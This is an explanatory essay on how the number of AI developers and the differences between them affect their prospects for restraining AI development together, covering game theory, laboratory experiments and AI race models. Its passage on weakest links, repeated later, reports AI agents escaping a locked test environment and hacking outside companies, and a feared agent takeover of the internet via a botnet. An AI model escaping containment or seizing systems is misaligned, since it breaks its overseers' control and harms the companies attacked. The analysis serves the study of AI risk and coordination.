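# How the number and asymmetry of AI developers affect prospects for mutual restraint

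## What is mutual restraint, and what changes with more than two developers?

Mutual restraint among AI developers means that several companies or states hold back together when each could push ahead. Restraint is the deliberate choice to develop or deploy AI more slowly or more carefully than one could, at some sacrifice to oneself. The sacrifice is part of the definition, so a company that delays a product because it does not work is not restraining itself. Mutual restraint is hard to achieve because each developer may gain by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all might be safer if all held back.

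Restraint takes several forms. A developer can slow its training of new models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer can also delay releasing a finished system until tests show it to be safe, or abandon a project that fails to meet a safety standard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count both among the marks of responsible development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A developer can also accept costly safety standards, including outside inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He also called for "pacing",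 which means running development below full speed without stopping it, and other major developers backed his call, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Developers who hold back lose more than the money they spend on tests. Askell and colleagues also count weaker products (a self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but less useful), revenue from systems never built, and above all the loss of first place. The first company to market may win customers who find it hard to switch, and it gets the first claim on scarce chips, data and researchers. They concede that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can free-ride on the leader's research. In those cases, developers lose little by holding back, and there is not much of a race.

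This section concerns frontier developers, which are companies or state projects able to build AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the main ones at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but xAI, Meta and dozens of Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also build competitive models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of such companies wrote that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

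### Two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this pressure precise. In a simple example with two developers, each can restrain or defect, which means pressing ahead whether or not anyone promised to hold back. A developer that restrains gives up 1 and adds 0.6 in safety for both developers. If both restrain, each receives 1.2 and gives up 1, a net gain of 0.2. If only one restrains, it receives 0.6 and gives up 1, a net loss of 0.4, while its rival gains 0.6 without giving up anything. If neither restrains, both stay at 0.

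Whatever its rival does, a developer that restrains itself gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, so it is always 0.4 better off defecting. Both therefore defect and end at 0, although each would have had 0.2 if both had shown restraint. Their choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the AI companies' position in 2026.

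Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help developers cooperate. Four correspond to payoffs in this game: a large shared gain from restraining together (here only 0.2), a small loss from restraining alone (here 0.4), a small advantage from exploiting the other's restraint (here 0.6 instead of 0.2), and a large shared loss if nobody restrains. The fifth, trust, doesn't help here because a developer certain of its rival's restraint still does better by defecting. Trust can determine the outcome under other payoffs. In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to restrain as long as the other does, so only doubt about the other prevents restraint. In chicken, the worst result for both is that neither restrains, so each would restrain if the other would not, but each waits for the other to give way.

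The dilemma arises only when a developer loses more than it gains from its own restraint. Some precautions are worth taking without any agreement, because customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, injured parties sue and regulators step in. OpenAI's pause, for example, required no agreement with another developer. Askell and colleagues judge these incentives weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot tell how risky a complex system is. Mutual restraint concerns the additional precautions that no company would take out of self-interest alone.

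### From two developers to many

With more than two players, each may face some others who restrain themselves and some who do not. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the consequences in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The title refers to ice hockey players who went without helmets because their opponents did. One of them said that if the league made everybody wear a helmet, nobody would mind.

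Schelling simplified the problem by assuming that all players are alike and that only the number who restrain matters. He could then draw any such situation as two curves, showing a player's payoffs from restraining and from defecting as the number of others who restrain increases. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise because each player does better when more of the others restrain, and the curve for defecting is always higher.

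Suppose there are five developers. A developer that restrains itself gives up 1 unit of payoff, and each act of restraint gives 0.4 units to every developer, including the one that restrains itself. The table gives Schelling's two curves as numbers.

| Others who restrain | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
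| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, a developer gets 0.6 more by defecting, so five developers who each choose alone all defect and get 0. If all five restrained, each would get 1. If only three restrained, each of them would still get 0.2 more than if nobody restrained, even with the other two defecting. Three is therefore the critical mass, the smallest group whose members gain by restraining together even if nobody else does. Schelling called this number *k*. When each act of restraint takes *c* from the developer that restrains and gives everyone *b*, *k* is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*b*.

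In the two-developer game *k* was two, so restraint required both developers. With five developers, a group of three can restrain themselves while the other two do not. The three members gain 0.2 each, while the two outsiders gain 1.2 each. The outsiders are free riders, meaning that they benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves, like the farmer in CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* who uses a shared irrigation system but leaves its upkeep to the neighbours. Any one member would also do better by leaving the group (0.8 instead of 0.2), and the theory of stable coalitions deals with when such a group holds together.

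The two outsiders have no reason to join, even together. If both did, each would give up 1 and receive an extra 0.8. Schelling concluded from cases like this that a restraining group can be too large, in the sense that it leaves too few outsiders to form a worthwhile group of their own. With a sixth developer, there would be three outsiders, and each could gain 0.2 if they all restrained together.

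Whether more developers make restraint harder depends, in Schelling's analysis, on how *k* changes as the number of players grows. In his lighthouse example, shipowners need only enough contributors to spread the cost, however many others use the light. If restraint among developers works the same way, the critical mass stays at three with ten developers, and each gains 3 instead of 1 if all ten restrain. If safety instead depends on the share of developers who restrain, each act of restraint among ten developers gives everyone 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the critical mass rises to six. Restraint is harder still in his whaling example, where the outcome depends on the number of whalers outside the agreement. If enough of them hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can make their own restraint worthwhile.

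The temptation to defect also doesn't have to stay at 0.6. Among whalers it grows as restraint spreads, because an outsider can catch the whales that others spare. AI developers face something similar if customers leave the slower companies for one that doesn't slow down. But where restraint mainly means sharing the cost of common safety tests, each new member makes joining cheaper for the next.

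Schelling usually assumed that players can see each other's choices, but he warned that this is a special case and often an easy one. AI developers can see only some of each other's choices. Anyone can see that a company has not released a model, but outsiders cannot easily see how fast it is training the next one. Amodei presents his embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

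### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In the five-developer example the efforts add up, so each act of restraint is worth 0.4 no matter who else restrains. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in 1983 that while some shared goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, many depend instead on the smallest single effort (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with the defence of a city. If the city's safety depends on the strength of its wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the least diligent builder decides the outcome. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, one good builder is enough.

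The incentives depend on how the developers' efforts combine to produce the benefit, even when the size of the benefit stays the same. Full restraint by five developers brings each of them a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1. If the benefit arrives only when all five restrain, as with a weakest link, a developer that defects from full restraint sees its net benefit fall from 1 to 0. None wants to defect, so full restraint is an equilibrium. No restraint is also an equilibrium, because a developer that restrains alone bears the cost and gets no benefit. The game is then a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If the benefit instead arrives as soon as any one developer does the work, that developer ends with 1 and the other four with 2 each, so every developer would prefer that another do it.

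Free riding should therefore be least common in weakest-link games and most common in best-shot games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction and found strong support for it. However, their participants chose in sequence, and Varian shows that when one player moves after seeing the other's choice, the weakest-link game has only one equilibrium, in which effort is highest. The design therefore removed the uncertainty about others' choices that makes a stag hunt hard. The finding applies more readily to developers who can observe one another's choices than to those who can't.

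Of AI's dangers, loss of control looks most like a weakest-link problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. No other developer's caution could have prevented this. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A single developer, the fastest, also determines when a dangerous ability first exists.

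Harms that accumulate with use, such as fraud or lost jobs, behave more like a sum. A developer that restrains itself removes its own share of them, provided its customers do not move to a rival. Safety research comes closest to a best shot, since a method for detecting deception in AI models can serve every developer once one of them publishes it. Few real cases fit any of these models exactly. For example, a strict weakest-link model leaves out the fact that two careless developers are presumably more dangerous than one.

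### The number of developers and the differences between them

The discussion so far has treated developers as identical, but real developers differ. An asymmetry is any difference between developers that changes how much they lose or gain from restraint. Developers differ in lead, which is how far the leader is ahead of the others, and in resources such as money, chips and staff. Their stakes also differ, since a company that sells only AI has more to lose from a slow year than one with a profitable search engine. They also differ in their beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and in their risk attitude, which is how much danger they will accept for a given gain, so two companies that agree a project has a 5 percent chance of disaster may still disagree about whether to go ahead.

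The size of a lead depends on how it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3, 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The two comparisons use different models and different tests, so they do not contradict each other. But a leader that paused for four months would lose its whole lead by the first estimate and keep part of it by the second.

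Differences between developers can make restraint easier or harder. Suppose there are still five developers, the benefit is still 0.4, and developers still give up an average of 1 by restraining, but three give up 0.5, one gives up 1 and the last gives up 2.5. Two of the first three now gain 0.3 each by restraining together, so the critical mass falls from three to two. But the last developer would be 0.5 worse off even if all five restrained. Schelling found the same pattern when he let his players differ. Those who give up the least can form a worthwhile group early, while some of those who give up the most may never have a reason to join. The outcome also now depends on which developers restrain as well as how many.

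Varian's model separates the effect of the number of developers from the effect of differences between them, which people often conflate because a larger group usually contains more variety. Each party chooses an effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit, and gains 1 if the system holds, which happens with probability *P*(*x*). It adds effort until the last unit raises that probability by just *c*, so parties with higher costs stop earlier. In the weakest-link case, where reliability depends on the lowest effort, nobody gains by exceeding that effort, so the party with the highest cost sets the level for all. Adding identical parties doesn't change the highest cost, so their number makes no difference, at least when they settle on the best of the many possible equilibria. If costs differ, each newcomer may have the highest cost yet, and the system becomes less reliable as the group grows.

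When safety depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, a larger group of identical parties makes the same total effort as a smaller one. The total that would be best for all of them rises with the group's size, so the shortfall grows. If the parties instead differ in how easily they can provide safety, a larger group is more likely to include one that finds it easy. In Varian's model, that party makes all the effort, and the system becomes more reliable.

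When a single unrestrained developer is enough to cause harm, as in a weakest-link problem, adding AI developers raises the danger largely because developers differ. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing restraint on any terms. The chance of at least one such developer is 19 percent in a group of two, 41 percent in a group of five and 65 percent in a group of ten. If developers were all alike, adding more would not raise that chance.

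## Can a single defector spoil restraint for everyone?

If any one developer can cause a disaster, restraint is a weakest-link problem and protects nobody unless every developer takes part. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could then lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

In the weakest-link version of the five-developer game, restraining lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and each developer gains 2 if all five restrain. A developer that restrains therefore ends with 1 if the other four also restrain and −1 if any of them defects. A developer that defects gets 0. If a developer puts the chance that the other four will all restrain at *P*, its expected payoff from restraining is 2*P* − 1, so restraining is better than defecting only if *P* is above 50 percent.

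A developer with one rival needs to be more than 50 percent confident that the rival will show restraint, and a developer with several needs to be that confident that all of them will. If the rivals decide independently and each shows restraint with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p* raised to the number of rivals. For that chance to exceed 50 percent, *p* must be above about 84 percent in a group of five developers and about 93 percent in a group of ten. If ten developers each thought every rival was 90 percent likely to show restraint, all ten would defect, because each would see only a 39 percent chance that the other nine would all do so.

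Restraint is worthwhile for a developer if the joint probability that all its rivals show restraint exceeds the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. A worse disaster increases the benefit of restraint, so it lowers the probability required. The table shows how confident a developer must be in each rival when restraint costs 1.

| Developers | If full restraint brings each 2 | If full restraint brings each 10 |
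|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 71% | 32% |
| 5 | 84% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% |

All of these figures assume that developers decide independently. If a developer expects its rivals either all to restrain themselves or all to refuse, the figure for two developers applies to any number. AI developers do watch each other closely. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and each company may still decide separately whether to slow down.

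Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested which assumption better predicts behaviour. Students in Pittsburgh played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. When cooperating meant giving up $9, experienced players in pairs cooperated in 45 percent of the rounds after the first, and those in groups of four in 0.6 percent. When it meant giving up $1, groups of four cooperated 41 percent of the time and groups of ten 18 percent. Larger groups cooperated less in both cases, roughly as the formula for independent rivals predicts. The formula was less accurate for first-round choices, where a smaller sacrifice encouraged more people to try cooperating than it implied.

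### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence on weakest links comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each participant chose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only 10 cents. An extra unit of effort cost 10 cents and returned 20 cents if everybody matched it, the same ratio as in the game above.

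Groups of 14 to 16 students played several rounds without talking, and after each round they learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent of them had dropped to the lowest effort. But of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the highest effort.

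The students in the large groups understood the game but were afraid that someone else would choose a low number. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 96 percent chose 7 by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84 percent were back at 1 within five rounds.

Pairs whose members changed every round showed no clear trend, so the fixed pairs succeeded partly because they met the same partner each time. In related experiments, the payoff depended on the group's median effort rather than its lowest, and groups of nine settled at whatever median they started with. A large group could therefore avoid falling to the lowest effort when one low choice did not determine everyone's payoff. Crawford uses a simplified game with two levels of effort to explain why high effort is so fragile when the lowest choice sets the payoff. If players meet in random pairs, high effort remains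 the better choice as long as more than half of the population chooses it, but if everyone plays in a single group, one low choice makes low effort better for all.

Later experiments narrowed down the size at which coordination fails. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, pooled results from several of them. By the fifth round, 86 percent of 37 pairs were at the highest effort, compared with 18 percent of 27 groups of three and none of 24 groups with six or more members. Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, also found a significant difference between groups of three and groups of six. Most of the decline occurs when a third player is added, which matters for a frontier that three companies lead and others are trying to reach.

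### Growth and communication

Weber also found a way to reach high effort in large groups. He began with two participants, let them settle, and then added others, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers could see the lowest effort in every earlier round. Five of these groups kept their lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those reached 7. In three other sessions, the newcomers could not see this record, and all three groups fell to the lowest effort by the time they had eight members. All five groups that started with twelve also fell to the lowest effort. With so few sessions, the advantage over groups that started large is statistically weak, but no large group had reached 7 in the earlier experiments.

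In a follow-up, *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, participants could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups offered economies of scale. Large groups with high effort emerged in most of the communities. They grew from small groups whose members kept their own effort high and did not overreact when another member's effort briefly fell.

AI developers could copy part of this, with two or three holding back first, opening their records to outsiders, and admitting others gradually. But Weber's waiting participants could not lower anyone's payoff until they joined, whereas an AI developer outside the group keeps building AI. If one outsider is enough to cause disaster, the first members get no protection while they wait for the rest.

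The players in most of these experiments could not talk to each other, whereas AI developers can. Vespa and colleagues let groups of four exchange messages before a game in which silent groups had almost never cooperated. Cooperation rose to 95 percent in the first round and was 80 percent afterwards. Talking no longer helped when they changed the game so that cooperation was barely worth sustaining even if everyone expected it, because communication can remove doubt about what others intend but doesn't give them more reason to cooperate.

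Communication also works less well when nobody knows how much restraint is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) put participants in groups of ten and gave each member 20 tokens to contribute or keep. If the group missed a threshold, a disaster cost everyone €15. In the weakest-link version, every member had to reach the threshold, while in the other only the total counted. Members exchanged non-binding pledges before choosing.

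| Average chance of avoiding the disaster | Every member must reach the threshold | The total must reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | 90% | 60% |
| Uncertain threshold | 15% | 50% |

Without pledges, the 90 percent figure fell to 30 percent. Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution in the weakest-link groups. The difference came from a few members who gave little or nothing, which the others could not make up for. Earlier experiments had found that uncertainty also ruined cooperation under the rule where the total counts, so the 50 percent figure is less certain than the collapse to 15 percent. AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, since nobody can tell them exactly how much they need to slow down.

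### When one defector is enough to cause a disaster

All of this evidence applies to AI only to the extent that one reckless developer is about as dangerous as several. Suppose each unrestrained developer has the same independent chance of causing a disaster. The table shows the total risk for two values of that chance.

| Unrestrained developers | 5% chance each | 50% chance each |
|---|---|---|
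| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 96.9% |

If each of five developers poses a 5 percent risk, restraint by four of them cuts the total risk from 22.6 to 5 percent, even if the fifth presses ahead. The first to restrain lowers the risk by 4.1 percentage points and the last by 5, so each developer's restraint is worth nearly the same whatever the others do. This is close to the game in which efforts add up. If each poses a 50 percent risk, the first lowers the total by only 3.1 points and the last by 50, which is close to a weakest-link game. A developer that thinks each rival is only modestly dangerous therefore cannot argue that one remaining defector makes its own restraint useless.

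The effect of a single defector also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. If all developers use similar methods, their systems may share a hidden flaw. If that flaw is what causes the disaster, five reckless developers are hardly more dangerous than one, so a single defector leaves most of the risk in place even when the risk is small.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a model closer to the case where efforts add up, in which each lab's research adds to a hazard that all labs share. If one lab alone adopts the pace that would be best for all labs together, its rivals slow down part of the way. Its restraint therefore has some effect, though much less than a common rule would.

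A defector must also be capable enough to do harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing firms, the danger depends on the more capable firm's position relative to a safety threshold. The threshold rises as safety research advances, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Suppose the leader stops at the threshold, a defector is six months of full-speed progress below it, and the threshold rises at half that speed. The defector then needs twelve months to reach it, or six if safety research stalls. Until then its racing is harmless in this sense, although it uses up the time the others have gained.

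How capable an AI must be to pose a threat depends on the type of threat. AI agents that can break into a company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, presumably need less skill than agents that could take over the internet. A lagging developer can therefore have AI that is capable enough for dangerous cybercrime but well short of the level at which loss of control becomes a danger.

The remaining developers and their governments may also be able to respond before any harm occurs. If the defector needs twelve months to become dangerous and they discover the defection after three, they have nine months to persuade it, strengthen their defences or have a government stop it. If they find out only when the defector's system escapes, they have no time. Inspection gives more warning. *Who Can Say No?* points to a precedent from 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to open their missile sites to inspectors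 from the other side. Amodei's embedded evaluators would serve a similar purpose in AI companies.

The all-or-nothing picture therefore best fits a sudden loss of control that begins inside a developer at or near the frontier, out of sight of the others. It holds only if such a developer is very likely to cause the disaster or if all developers share the same flaw. It fits poorly for harms that grow with use, and for a developer far below the danger level whose progress outsiders can follow. If nobody is watching a developer, or if a developer misjudges the danger of its own system, the all-or-nothing picture can apply where the milder one otherwise would.

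### When a defector makes the others give up

A defector can also end restraint without causing a disaster itself. A company with excellent safety practices could refuse to slow down and take customers from its rivals, which would push those rivals to speed up again. The danger would then come from the companies that had been holding back.

Developers already treat their restraint as conditional in this way. The slowdown proposals of September 2026 depend on mutual collaboration, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei accepts that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Chinese developers can have this effect just by being close behind, even if they build nothing dangerous. OpenAI wrote a similar condition into the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous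 capabilities. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), the policy calls for assessing competitive dynamics only as a possible reason to tolerate more risk.

Defections give the other developers good reason to give up restraint only when too few of them remain. In the five-developer game where efforts add up, the critical mass is three, so the others still gain by holding back after one or two defections, but not after a third. In the all-or-nothing game, they stop gaining after the first defection.

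People sometimes give up sooner than this arithmetic requires. Some members may stay only because they expect the rest to stay. They may also have threatened to quit to deter defection, and must then carry out the threat or lose credibility. In experiments by Vespa and colleagues, players were more forgiving after a failed attempt at cooperation when cooperating cost $1 than when it cost $9. Developers that lose little by holding back can likewise wait to see whether a defector returns.

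A small secret project may cause a disaster without ending anyone's restraint, because the other developers do not know it exists. A large company that openly refuses to slow down is easier to inspect and stop before it causes harm, but every rival sees the refusal and can use it as a reason to speed up.

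## Do models of AI races find that more developers means more danger?

In most models of AI races, danger rises with the number of developers, but in the best-known model, extra developers make the race slightly safer under some conditions. In the games discussed so far, each developer chose between restraint and defection. In race models, each developer decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first.

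*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced one of the first models of AI races, and many later models extend or respond to it. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

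The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0.5 it is half as bad.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 point to its score. If μ is 1, that point lifts the weakest possible team level with the strongest. If μ is 4, it covers only a quarter of the gap between them, so cutting corners changes the winner less often.

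### When nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, all teams face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe. This costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

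*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. The risk rises because a team's carelessness harms it only when it wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so cutting corners does a team less harm on average but still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Halving enmity would offset a doubling of the number of teams.

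### When everyone knows who is ahead

If every team knows every team's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a lead of Δ, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The leader can raise its safety without being overtaken until these two amounts are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

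More teams make this race more dangerous by narrowing the average gap between the best two. That gap is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. When μ and *e* are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent. However, a newcomer that ranks third or lower doesn't change the risk, and one that is far ahead of everyone else lowers it.

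### When more teams reduce the danger

The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. A strong team then expects to win and takes few risks, while a weak team cuts corners. In equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

again up to full safety. Any given team becomes less careful as rivals join, because a slightly higher score helps it against all of them at once. But the most capable team always wins, and the best of five is usually stronger than the best of two. The table gives the total risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

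| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 55.6% | 72.2% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

At μ = 4, a team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is at least 1.5 in a race of two, or at least 3 in a race of five. The winner falls below this threshold 14 percent of the time with two teams and 24 percent with five. But with five teams it tends to fall short by a smaller proportion, so its average risk when it does is one in six, compared with one in three with two teams. The total risk is therefore lower with five teams.

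Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner. At μ = 4 this is only part of the reason, because five teams produce a winner below the full-safety level more often than two do. Above a μ of about 4.8, five teams produce such a winner less often than two, and the advantage of the larger field grows. At μ = 8 the risk is 1.2 percent with two teams and 0.1 percent with five.

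The reversal is a weak argument for having more AI developers. It begins at a μ of about 3.8 when enmity is 0.5 and about 7.3 when enmity is 1, and at those values the risk with two teams is already near or below 5 percent. It also requires that teams know little about each other. AI developers hide their unreleased models, but anyone can compare the released ones, which brings the race closer to the case where everyone knows who is ahead and extra teams always raise the risk.

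### When teams copy what works

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that more teams make safety harder. In their model, teams imitate whatever has worked well for others. In each round of a race, a team works either safely, which takes extra resources, or unsafely, which is faster. The first team to finish wins a large prize, split if there is a tie. A team that always works unsafely loses everything with probability *p*.

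Suppose the prize matters far more than any income along the way and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If all teams work unsafely, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They would be better off all working safely if *p* is above 33 percent, because 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is then less than 1. The number of teams doesn't affect this comparison, because they split the prize equally either way.

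The number does affect whether safe work spreads. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if every rival is safe too, and its share is then 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of teams. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. Han and colleagues compared these payoffs across all possible mixes of teams and found that safe work is the likelier habit to take over only if

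*p* > 1 − 1/(1.5 × *N* × *H*),

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

| Teams | Risk above which all would be better off safe | Risk above which safe work spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, teams race even though all would do better if none did. This range grows with every added team, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. The thresholds stay the same if a disaster also destroys what the safe teams have earned, since safe teams earn little in a race that another team wins.

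When the prize is far off, income from ordinary products matters more, and the number of teams affects even whether they would be better off as a group working safely. Each team's share of a fixed market shrinks as others join, but its safety costs stay the same, so safe work can leave the teams better off only if the whole market is worth more than their combined safety costs. This calculation counts only the developers' earnings, so it can favour unsafe work that would be bad for everyone else.

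### Luck and the loser's mistakes

In the Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, increases. A state that is 0.5 ahead in score wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 6.

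How states respond to knowing each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the race. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one cut corners. The danger from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only in a decisive race, where a small lead is nearly certain to win. In one example with high enmity, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. Having several developers close to the lead should therefore be most dangerous when small leads decide the outcome, although Emery-Xu and colleagues did not test this with more than two states.

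Their historical examples also involve two rivals. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted of producing missiles in great numbers without showing them, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The satellite launch of October 1957, by contrast, revealed a real but narrow Soviet lead, and the United States put up its own satellite within four months.

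A more serious limitation for counting developers is that only the winner can cause a disaster in the original model. A sixth team may push the others to take more risks, but it adds no risk of its own unless it wins. Real developers can cause harm during a race, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped in July 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too, and found that both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses 45 percent less safety when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. With more developers, each one's precautions would presumably be an even smaller share of the total.

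### Sharing the prize

Teams in the original model skimp on safety because the winner gets so much more than the losers, and they cannot agree to change this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement that the winner must give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, which has the same effect as lowering enmity.

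If teams pledge half the prize and consider money spent on these causes 60 percent as valuable as money they keep, their effective enmity falls by 37.5 percent. In a race of five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, with μ and *e* at 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 68 percent. If they pledged everything, no team would have a reason to cut corners. The number of teams still matters because, in the version Bova and colleagues propose, the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed. The losers must also trust the winner to keep its pledge, even though it may have become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

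### Differences between teams

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams differ in capability, but this is set by chance, so each is equally likely to be the strongest. The teams all have the same level of enmity and the same view of the danger. In Han and colleagues' model, teams differ only in whether they work safely, and any team may compete with any other.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the two-team version of Han and colleagues' race on networks, where each team competes only with its neighbours. When all teams had the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. When a few teams had many connections and most had few, unsafe work became less common in almost every setting. Well-connected teams influence many others, so a regulator might change a whole population's behaviour by targeting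 a few of them. However, the simulations are weak evidence about a frontier with three leading companies, because they used populations of 100 or more and their teams differed in connections rather than in lead or resources.

### Time to wait and time to retaliate

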